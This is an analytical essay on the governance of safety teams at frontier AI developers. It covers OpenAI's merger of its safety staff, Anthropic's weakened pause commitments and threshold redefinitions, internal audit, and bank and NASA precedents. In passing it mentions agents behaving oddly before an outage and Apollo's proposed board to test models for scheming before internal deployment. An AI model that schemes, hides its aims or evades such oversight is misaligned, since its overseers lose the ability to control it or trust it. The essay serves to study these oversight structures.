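Much of the disagreement would be resolved if a company separated two jobs that it tends to call by the same name. One is building tests and safeguards, which takes constant contact with engineers and benefits greatly from being merged into their teams. The other is judging whether the results are good enough, which requires access to the engineers' evidence but not a place in their chain of command. Banks divide the work in roughly this way, with staff who manage risk inside each trading business and a separate risk department that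 can challenge them. A frontier developer could do the same with a group of perhaps ten people who review all the evidence but don't build models, tests or safeguards.

Under this division, judges who build nothing can fall behind. AI models change within months, and someone who hasn't run an evaluation for a year may not notice that the latest evaluation was too easy. A company could deal with this by rotating staff between the two jobs, as long as nobody judged a safeguard they had recently built.

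### The halts that followed the merger

After OpenAI merged its safety staff into its research organisation, it slowed work on Astra in August, paused training in September, and three days later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1. Jain explained the cancellation in public, although she was working under a research executive. If the merger had left the safety staff powerless, the company should have stopped very little. The halts are therefore good evidence against the strongest claim made for separation, that a safety team inside a research organisation can't be part of a decision to stop.

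They are much weaker evidence that the merger helped, because they all followed the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI has not said who made the decisions. The Next Web noted that the restraint came in August, after the team most associated with producing it had reportedly gone in July, but added that this order doesn't prove a connection.

Two or three months is also too short to judge a new structure. OpenAI tested Astra against thresholds from a framework it had written in April 2025, and many of the people who ran the tests had presumably learned their work under the old arrangement. A company can keep relying on a separate team's tests, habits and expertise for some time, so if merging does weaken a safety group, the damage would show later, when the old tests have become too easy and someone has to argue for spending money on harder ones.

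The Next Web proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it. OpenAI has done well by that standard, since it announced the September training pause itself and confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 the day the news came out. But the standard measures openness, and a company can be open about decisions its reviewers had no part in. It would be better evidence if Jain's staff held back a profitable model in a year with no break-ins, over a danger that customers would never notice. It would then be hard to argue that they needed a separate department to do it.

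## Can the company rewrite the rules that give a group its power?

A company can weaken a risk group without cutting its staff or budget by changing the policy the group applies. If the policy requires a halt at a certain threshold, a reviewer only has to show that a model has crossed it, but if managers delete that requirement, the reviewer has to use the same evidence to persuade them to stop. Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, and Anthropic has revised its framework eight times since 2023.

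### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI notes that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

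Anthropic dropped it on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what the company plans to do by itself in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. The columns differ most for AI that dramatically speeds up research. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends controls that even a chief executive could not get around. Its own plans are to research better security, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models' alignment and publish the results. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

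Anthropic's main reason was that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while careless rivals carried on. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also gave reasons from its own experience. It had expected its thresholds to produce agreement about when AI had become dangerous, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models were available by the time such trials ended. Governments had done less than it hoped. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND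 described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected that option because such loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. This counts in its favour, since outsiders would have found it harder to notice that a rule had no effect than that it had been deleted.

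According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which quotes TIME, chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. Under the current procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The two people who decide whether a model may proceed therefore also propose the rules for that decision, and the trust cannot veto those rules.

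### What a reviewer can still demand

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still requires the company to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety argument. It must then match their precautions, and delay if it needs time to do so.

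These conditions don't cover the case that worries people most. Suppose Anthropic is three weeks ahead of a rival with weak safeguards. Neither condition applies, because three weeks isn't a clear lead and not all of Anthropic's competitors are careful. A reviewer who wants Anthropic to wait would have to argue for it without a rule that supports waiting.

The officer could still insist on a written explanation. In its risk reports, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and must acknowledge significant risks even if rivals' models pose them too. If the public version of a report on a highly capable model leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge the conclusions, Anthropic must commission a full external review. Any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that the redactions are that serious, so the chief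 executive cannot block the review by disagreeing.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. A reviewer can ask for such a pause, but she can't enforce it as she could a pause required by the 2023 policy.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic meets the threshold for automated AI research in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

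Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared the wording in three versions of the company's share filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it admitted that this had happened before. In the third version, it said it had met the threshold, based on its forecasts for later models and the general speed of its progress rather than on the models it already had. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy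 page.

The announcement did not trigger a halt. Anthropic's 2023 promise would have required it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for the new level. The current policy instead gives it a list of work to do, part of which it had finished early. One goal was to build an internal method that could get past its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the combined efforts of outsiders it rewards for trying. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed this on October 6, almost three months ahead of schedule. A nonbinding goal can evidently still lead to work, although this one did not require the company to hold back a product.

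The announcement's effect on the stricter rules is less clear. Anthropic is firmly required to commission an external review only when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold. A day before the announcement, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to cross it. Anthropic could therefore say that it had met the threshold as a company but that none of its models triggered the requirement. Its plans for this stage do include externally reviewed reports, and it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

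The first condition for a delay may also be impossible to meet. Anthropic now expects models that would cross the threshold, but it would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. OpenAI's High rating for the stronger version of GPT-6.2, released a week later, makes that hard to show, even though the two companies define their thresholds differently.

On November 30 Amodei announced two steps that the policy did not explicitly require. Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It is unclear whether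 the threshold prompted either step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards laws he wanted for the whole industry.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thought the waiting period was far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. The waits would then add only 84 days in total. A company could use that time well if it already knew which tests to run, but it would have little time to invent new ones.

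The six-week delay is more substantial than the pauses that followed the summer's break-ins, and better evidence of restraint. It also shows that Anthropic can accept a short delay on its own, despite its argument against pausing on its own. But the chief executive announced the delay, and the company did not credit a reviewer. If he decides next year that six weeks is too long, the policy gives nobody a way to insist on the delay unless one of the two conditions applies.

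### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI kept its thresholds in April 2025 but added an exception to the safeguards that go with them. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements in an area where another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

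Suppose a rival releases a model that gives anyone detailed help with a known biological weapon. An attacker whom ChatGPT refuses can switch to that model, so OpenAI's strictest refusals would prevent fewer attacks while still frustrating honest biologists. The best argument for the clause is that relaxing some of those refusals might then do little harm.

The weakness is that OpenAI would measure the extra risk from a starting point that the rival had already raised. If the chance of a disaster had risen from 2% to 10%, an adjustment that added half a percentage point could look minor. Ten such adjustments, by one company or several, would add five points. OpenAI must stay more careful than the rival, but that still lets it move a long way towards the rival's standard.

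The clause still appears to be in force, since OpenAI was using the April 2025 framework when it released Astra in September 2026. The changes OpenAI described after the attack on Hugging Face concerned monitoring, isolation and the escalation of warnings. The framework requires OpenAI to announce any adjustment it makes under the clause, and it does not appear to have announced one, which suggests that it hasn't used the clause.

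Under the clause, a member of the Safety Advisory Group can show that safeguards fall below the usual standard and still be overruled, because a manager can reply that a rival's actions have changed the standard. But the manager would have to supply evidence about the rival, and the company would have to acknowledge the change publicly. Anthropic's 2026 policy also takes rivals into account, but it requires a delay only in limited circumstances, whereas OpenAI's policy starts with a requirement and lists the conditions for relaxing it. OpenAI's approach gives a reviewer stronger grounds for objecting if the company applies those conditions strictly.

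### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' vote

If managers can rewrite a policy, the next safeguard is a body they do not appoint, and Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to be one. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised enough money.

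By October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the trust elected a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Fortune described these terms in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

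Investors who want Anthropic to launch faster cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy, which protects the company from one of the pressures that sceptics describe. It can accept an expensive delay without fearing that shareholders will replace its leaders. Shareholders can't dictate the rules, but they can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for the company to raise money.

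Protection from the founders is weaker. The directors whom the trust elects could refuse to approve a change that weakened the safety policy. But although the trust's power has no end date, an amendment can change it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. Anthropic's employees could give that support by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees helped defeat their board in 2023 by threatening to leave.

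That would still be harder than editing a policy. The founders would need support from people outside their group, and a public quarrel with the trustees would alarm customers and governments. Employees might also refuse to go along, since many joined because of the company's promises about safety. The structure is therefore most useful against a change that much of the staff would oppose, and less useful against one that the founders and staff both wanted, such as relaxing a rule to avoid falling behind OpenAI.

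The trustees also have to recognise a bad change. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. It can demand an outside review, which helps because the trustees can hear from someone who knows how a test might mislead. In February, however, the company dropped its promise to pause despite consulting the trust. The board voted unanimously, so any directors the trust had chosen also supported the change.

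### Learning from experience, or retreat

Anthropic has always described its policy as a living document, and a company that never revised its rules would end up enforcing bad ones. The table lists some of the main changes to the policy.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect on the company's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines crowded out better tests | More |
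| March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | It added unnecessary complexity | More |
| May 2025 | The security standard for the third safety level excludes more kinds of insider | Theft by employees was not the main danger at that level | More |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | One company's pause could leave careless rivals in front | More |
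| April 2026 | The trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None published with the change | Less |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, instead of all regular-clearance staff | Some information was too sensitive to share so widely | More |
| July 2026 | The company must disclose when it redacts a public report | None published, though it already did this | Slightly less |

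On the favourable reading, Anthropic learned from experience that some of its rules were badly designed. In 2024, for example, after a year of testing every three months, the company found that its teams were running tests often at the expense of improving them, and it lengthened the interval. Anthropic also credits the old policy with leading it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it needed to meet its third safety level. It activated that level's safeguards in May 2025.

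Critics see a pattern of retreat. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had dropped its promise about tests for the next level and asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had a defined process for updates. The full policy's changelog now records the decision, but that month's summary on Anthropic's policy page mentions a new promise to re-examine its thresholds and omits the dropped promise.

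In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026), Mowshowitz accepted much of the criticism but gave Anthropic credit for candour, writing that openly breaking commitments showed more integrity than "silently breaking them later". An open change does let employees object and customers leave, but it doesn't restore the reviewer's power to require a pause.

Timing helps to show whether a company is learning or retreating, because a retreating company should change its rules as they begin to constrain it, whereas changes that come from learning should happen at many different times. Anthropic narrowed the security standard on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards for that level. Its reasoning was partly sound, because biological misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of users than from a stolen model, but the change also made the standard easier to meet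 just as it came into use. The February 2026 rewrite came two weeks after the company had said it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research. No public evidence shows that it was about to have to pause, but the rule was closer to requiring a pause than it had been in 2023.

Another way to judge a rule change is to ask whether the company learned something it could not have known when it made the promise. The ambiguous biology tests meet this standard, because Anthropic had to build and run them to learn that the results would be unclear. The argument about careless rivals is weaker, because competition was just as foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic says it already expected that one company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels and hoped governments would help. It then learned that the help had not come. One could conclude that the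 promise was unrealistic, or that it mattered even more because nobody else would stop a dangerous model.

The threshold for automated AI research is the closest comparison, because Anthropic revised its definition as its models approached it. In February the company set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. In April it specified that "progress" meant progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity. That standard is harder to meet, since twice as much research does not always produce twice as much progress. On July 8 it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

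Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but help from AI restored it to normal. Research would have been twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic would not have met the threshold. The company argued that such a trend might continue without the runaway acceleration that the threshold was meant to catch. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward, because METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had a week later, on July 15, had crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

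The July definition also counted a doubling that the company expected but had not yet seen, and Anthropic relied on that wording in November to announce that it had met the threshold. A company trying to avoid the threshold would have had little reason to include that wording. But by then, meeting the threshold had much milder consequences for the company than it might have had before February, so the announcement is weaker evidence of self-restraint than it would have been under the old promise.

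Better evidence would come from a rule that Anthropic tightened even though this hurt a product it was about to sell, or from internal records of who asked for each change. Those records would support the favourable reading if the people running the tests proposed the looser rules because the old ones wasted their time, and the critics if executives proposed them over the testers' objections. The published changelog includes the company's reasons but no dissent. As of December 2, Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version as current, so the company had not redefined the threshold since announcing that it had met it.

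## Which features give a group influence: rank, reporting line, information and staff support

If executives can rewrite the rules a risk group applies, the group also needs some other source of influence. Specialists in corporate governance usually look to the group's design, meaning how senior its head is, whom it reports to and what information it has access to. The group may also gain influence from the support of other employees, because managers can't carry out their plans without them. AI developers have hardly tried the stronger designs, so most of the evidence on whether design matters comes from banks and a space agency.

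### The three lines of defence

Many large companies organise their work on risk around the Three Lines Model, formerly called the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, who manage its risks and remain responsible for them. The second line is specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal auditors, who check the work of the other two and report to the board.

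At OpenAI, the engineers who train a model would be in the first line and the Safety Advisory Group in the second. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes decisions about risk, as the first line does, or challenges the people who make them, as the second line does. An officer who does both has to review their own decisions.

Non-executive directors work part-time and know mainly what executives tell them. Reports from a chief risk officer and a head of internal audit are meant to correct this weakness. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the chief risk officer tells directors how large a danger is, while the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that estimate. For example, a safety team might report that an AI model gave beginners no useful help with a biological weapon.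 An auditor could add that the testers had only three days and never tried the standard ways of getting round the model's refusals.

### The case for internal audit

Schuett argues that auditors would find weak practices that nobody else at an AI company has a reason to look for. The people who develop a model often test it too, and may play down a worrying result because they want to release the model. A pause would be so expensive that everyone involved has an incentive to judge the safeguards adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff interpret test results, interview those staff, and check whether the company follows its safety framework.

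Internal auditors could help employees who see something wrong. An engineer whose boss threatens to fire her for objecting to a release could go to the auditors, who don't answer to that boss. Because the auditors work for the company, she could describe a dangerous technique to them without revealing it to outsiders.

In 2026, the OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know what a team had seen agents doing in May. An auditor who traced a few such observations through the company in June might have found that they weren't reaching the people who could stop a run.

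Schuett concedes that audit adds friction, because researchers and executives may find it bureaucratic or fear that it will expose their mistakes. It can also delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He replies that a delay can also be good for the company, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But customers could see those mistakes, and a company has less to gain from a delay that protects people who will never buy its products.

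Executives also often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent, so Schuett recommends using external auditors and testers as well. Finally, the benefits depend on capable people, and few people know both auditing and AI. He suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing.

Auditors also can't stop a launch. They can tell directors that a safety report is unreliable, but it is up to the directors to act. Internal audit would therefore help most where the board is willing to intervene but poorly informed, and least where directors already know about a problem and defer to the chief executive.

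Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls, less fraud and better financial performance. These findings are encouraging, but an auditor looking for fraud can compare a company's accounts with an established standard, and nobody has yet developed an equivalent method for auditing a frontier developer.

### How a developer could set it up

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) breaks internal audit down into choices about what auditors examine, who employs them, how often they work and what they can see.

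Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them or how the company makes decisions. Examining a model gives the most direct evidence about its dangers, but it requires scarce experts, delays releases and soon goes out of date because users keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Auditing systems means checking controls such as access restrictions and monitoring, which change more slowly. Auditing decisions means checking safety committees, release approvals, the escalation of warnings and the controls on overrides. It is the cheapest of the three and causes the least delay.

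Auditing companies' decisions seems to be the best first step towards making risk groups harder to ignore. At OpenAI, for example, auditors could compare the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations with what the company did and report any differences to the board's safety committee, which would then not have to rely on the chief executive to report an override. The auditors would not need expertise in subjects such as virology to do this. But a company could follow its procedures and still release a dangerous model, so auditing decisions can't replace testing models.

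Deciding how often to audit is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. A company that audited its safeguards once a year could release three models between audits. The alternatives are quarterly audits, rapid reviews of particular problems, and continuous checks, all of which take more of the safety staff's time.

The auditors could be employees, outside contractors or both. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in using both, with an employee in charge and outside specialists helping. The employee could see the most sensitive technical material, while the specialists would see less of it or read it only in a secure room. This reduces the risk of leaks but leaves the specialists partly dependent on an employee for their evidence.

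### A separate board for internal deployment

Auditors review how a company makes decisions. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, goes further and proposes taking one decision about internal deployment away from management altogether. Most review procedures cover internal deployment less fully than release.

A company would create two bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The team, made up of technical and governance staff, would test a highly advanced model before colleagues could use it. It would look mainly for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The team would then restrict access according to the results and write a report on the tests and safeguards. The board would read the report, consult outside experts if unsure, and make the final decision.

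If the board approved the model, it would also decide who could use it and for what. For example, it might give security researchers full access and the sales team none. The company could limit how much critical code the model wrote on its own and require people to review that code before anyone used it.

Apollo prefers a board of independent outsiders, because employees have more conflicts of interest. For models that could affect national security, government officials could sit on it instead. This would be a large change for OpenAI and Anthropic, where executives now decide. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model for AI research would leave time for such a review, but management still makes the decision.

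The proposal has two weak points. The company would appoint the outside experts, and Apollo acknowledges that a board's value depends on whether others can disband or overrule it. The board would also rely on a team of employees for its evidence. A head of research who managed that team could influence what the board read without attending its meetings. The design would be stronger if the team reported directly to the board and internal auditors checked the team's work.

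### Risk managers in American banks

The best data on whether a risk group's design matters come from banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. It used annual reports and regulatory filings to score each bank for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score, called the Risk Management Index, measures how important the risk managers were within the bank and how well the board oversaw risk. Its components include whether one officer was responsible for risk across the whole company and how senior that officer was.

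They compared the index with each bank's tail risk, which is the average loss on its shares over their worst 5% of trading days in a year, or 12 to 13 days. If the shares fell by an average of 6% on those days, the bank's tail risk was 6%.

Banks with high scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better shareholder returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. In Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), an earlier version of the study, high-scoring banks had also held fewer of the private mortgage securities that did so much damage in the crisis. This suggests that they had avoided some of the risk in advance and were not just lucky.

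It is hard to tell whether a powerful risk manager makes a bank's loans safer, because a cautious bank may both appoint one and avoid dangerous loans anyway. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. They found that the banks that suffered most had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade and did not catch up. If banks chose their controls to match their risks, these banks should have strengthened their controls most. A bank's attitude to risk seems to last, and it may shape both its controls and its lending.

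A permanent culture of caution can't fully explain this, because from 1995 to 2010 a bank also tended to have lower tail risk in the year after its own score was higher. A new chief executive might still have tightened lending and promoted the risk manager at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli tested for such changes in attitude and concluded that they could not account for the entire result. Scores were also higher at banks with less capital and larger trading operations, and at those whose chief executives' pay rewarded volatility, so strong risk managers were not confined to cautious banks.

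A study of mortgage lenders measured a risk manager's power by their share of the money paid to the five best-paid executives. Borrowers defaulted less often at lenders where that share was larger. Pay is a crude measure of influence, but a company can't easily fake it in a policy document.

The results are encouraging for AI companies, but with the large reservation that much of the harm from an AI model would fall on people outside the company. The losses in the study fell on the banks and their shareholders, who therefore had good reason to want a risk manager to succeed. Even bank investors seemed to value strong risk management only in a crisis, since the study found no link between the index and share returns in ordinary years. Shareholders in an AI company may also see little benefit in a powerful risk group until something goes badly wrong.

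### NASA after the Columbia accident

NASA tried to separate technical judgement from schedules after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers who feared damage asked for images of the shuttle in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts.

The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and approve every exception to them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The people under pressure to launch could then no longer waive safety requirements themselves.

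Before the launch of the shuttle Discovery in 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because foam might come off the fuel tank again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, launched anyway. He argued that the foam mainly endangered the shuttle, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if they found damage. Scolese and O'Connor accepted the decision for the same reason, and Discovery returned safely.

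The two officials had rank and independence, but Griffin still overruled them. He did so knowingly, explained why, and took responsibility in public. At Google, by contrast, the reviewers' warning about Bard passed through a manager and may never have reached the executives. A separate reporting line can therefore make an override more deliberate even when it doesn't prevent one.

One launch can't show how often this happens, and the safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin judged the risk correctly. NASA also made its changes after a disaster that killed seven people. An AI company that hasn't had a comparable accident may find it harder to accept the delays.

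### Getting a warning to someone who can act

A senior and independent group is of little use if it hears about a danger too late. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses an American intelligence system as a model for how warnings should travel in a hypothetical government project to build AGI. The United States set up the system, called CRITIC, in 1959 to carry urgent warnings. By 1979 any government official could write one, and it went to all its recipients at once, ahead of less urgent messages. In the system's first year, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.

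A faster reporting channel would have helped OpenAI in May 2026 only if the team that saw the warning signs had recognised them as an emergency. Staff may not recognise an emergency when agents behave oddly every week. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore also recommends a list of abilities that staff must report whenever a model shows them, even if nobody is alarmed.

She also proposes a dissent channel that has to settle disagreements as well as record them. An employee who wanted to stay anonymous would have someone else argue their case. At Anthropic, the channel would help employees who object to a plan that is reckless but breaks no rule.

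Interviews with technology workers suggest that many problems arise before anyone writes a warning. Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 computing researchers and found pressure for speed, a lack of tools, and misconceptions and disagreements about what counted as a social impact. A researcher who thinks that harm is the responsibility of product teams won't report it, and a product team may assume that the researchers have already considered it.

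The same researchers helped to design a form for assessing the possible harms of their work. Deng and colleagues improved it with help from 16 people experienced in assessing or reviewing such harms, then had 15 research interns try it for a week, which revealed both strengths and limitations. A better form may help people notice a danger, but it can't make managers listen, and interns have very little power to influence them. The study also covers people assessing their own research, who are in a different position from reviewers assessing a colleague's product.

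Requiring staff to write about a project's risks may also achieve less than it seems to. In 2020, a leading AI conference began asking authors to discuss the effects of their work on society. An analysis of that year's papers, cited by Deng and colleagues, found that the quality of the answers was uneven. A company that required a risk statement for every project could get the same result unless someone with authority read the statements and sent back the bad ones.

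### What the developers have adopted

Few AI companies have adopted the features that seem to help in banks. The table shows some of the scores Stelling and colleagues gave the safety frameworks of seven developers, including G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. A challenge function is a group that can question management's decisions. The scores rate published promises, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues quote.

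| Company | Risk governance overall | Internal audit | Challenge function | Board oversight of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% | 10% or less | 10% or less |

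No company in the table scores well in every column. OpenAI has a board committee and an advisory group but has not promised internal audit, so its directors have the right to intervene but no independent check on what managers tell them. Microsoft has auditors but describes little that would let a specialist challenge an executive. None of the twelve companies had established a central team to coordinate all its work on risk.

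The companies also scored badly on risk culture, meaning whether employees treat risk as part of their ordinary work. Eight of the twelve got 10% or less. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, because it promised regular safety drills and interviews in which engineers could describe early warning signs. Companies did better on letting employees speak up. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90%, while OpenAI got 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

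OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that publicly halted valuable work in 2026, have the highest governance scores of the five leading developers. That fits the claim that design matters, but there are other explanations. Embarrassing incidents at both companies that year may have prompted the pauses. Both also publish more about their decisions, so outsiders are more likely to hear about a pause. And a company that cares about safety may both write a better policy and pause more often, just as a cautious bank may both promote its risk manager and avoid bad loans.

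### When other employees back the group

Even a group with little formal power can get its way if enough employees would refuse to go along with a decision. Employees' sympathy alone does not seem to be enough. Google launched Bard although many employees agreed with the criticism of it, and the staff protest over Timnit Gebru's departure led to an apology. Google did close its outside ethics council after employees objected to one member, but the company gave up very little by doing so.

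OpenAI's employees had far more effect in November 2023, when their threat to leave for Microsoft helped bring Sam Altman back after the board fired him. This is the clearest case of employees reversing a major decision at a frontier developer, and the board they defeated was supposed to oversee the company. Employees can therefore side with the chief executive against a risk group as well as support it.

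The largest show of concern about safety was the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28, 2026. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026). The signatories warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

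Fortune (2026) called the wording of the frontier lab employees' open letter careful and slightly vague. The commentator thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked for a way to coordinate in future and did not ask anyone to slow down now. The signatories did not ask their own employers to hold back a model or give a risk group a veto, and they did not threaten to stop work, so a company could welcome the letter without changing its plans.

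Managers also supported the letter. Mark Chen, whose research organisation includes OpenAI's safety teams, signed it, as did Jared Kaplan, who was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter is therefore poor evidence that employees can sway reluctant leaders. Altman also said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause, which weakens the suggestion that the letter caused the training pauses.

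The letter may also have helped reviewers indirectly. The OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it established "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. An employee who worries about a launch may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone, but objecting is less risky once she knows that hundreds of colleagues share her concern. A reviewer can also remind a chief scientist of what he signed. Google and OpenAI employees reasoned similarly in an earlier letter on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their view that attempts to divide the companies would work only "if none of us know where the others stand".

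By November, employees and managers were further apart. Several employees of frontier developers told Mills that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. Six days after her article appeared, Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's latest training delay. Worried employees may have influenced him, but neither the timing nor his own explanation shows this, and he had been calling for a slower pace since September.

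Employees can support a reviewer only if they know there is a dispute. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that in 2024, current and former staff of the two companies complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Secrecy inside a company has a similar effect. Anthropic reduced the risk of leaks when it narrowed access to its full risk reports in July 2026, but this may also have meant that fewer employees could tell when a reviewer was right.

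### Which conditions matter most

This ranking puts first the conditions with the best evidence that they affect expensive decisions.

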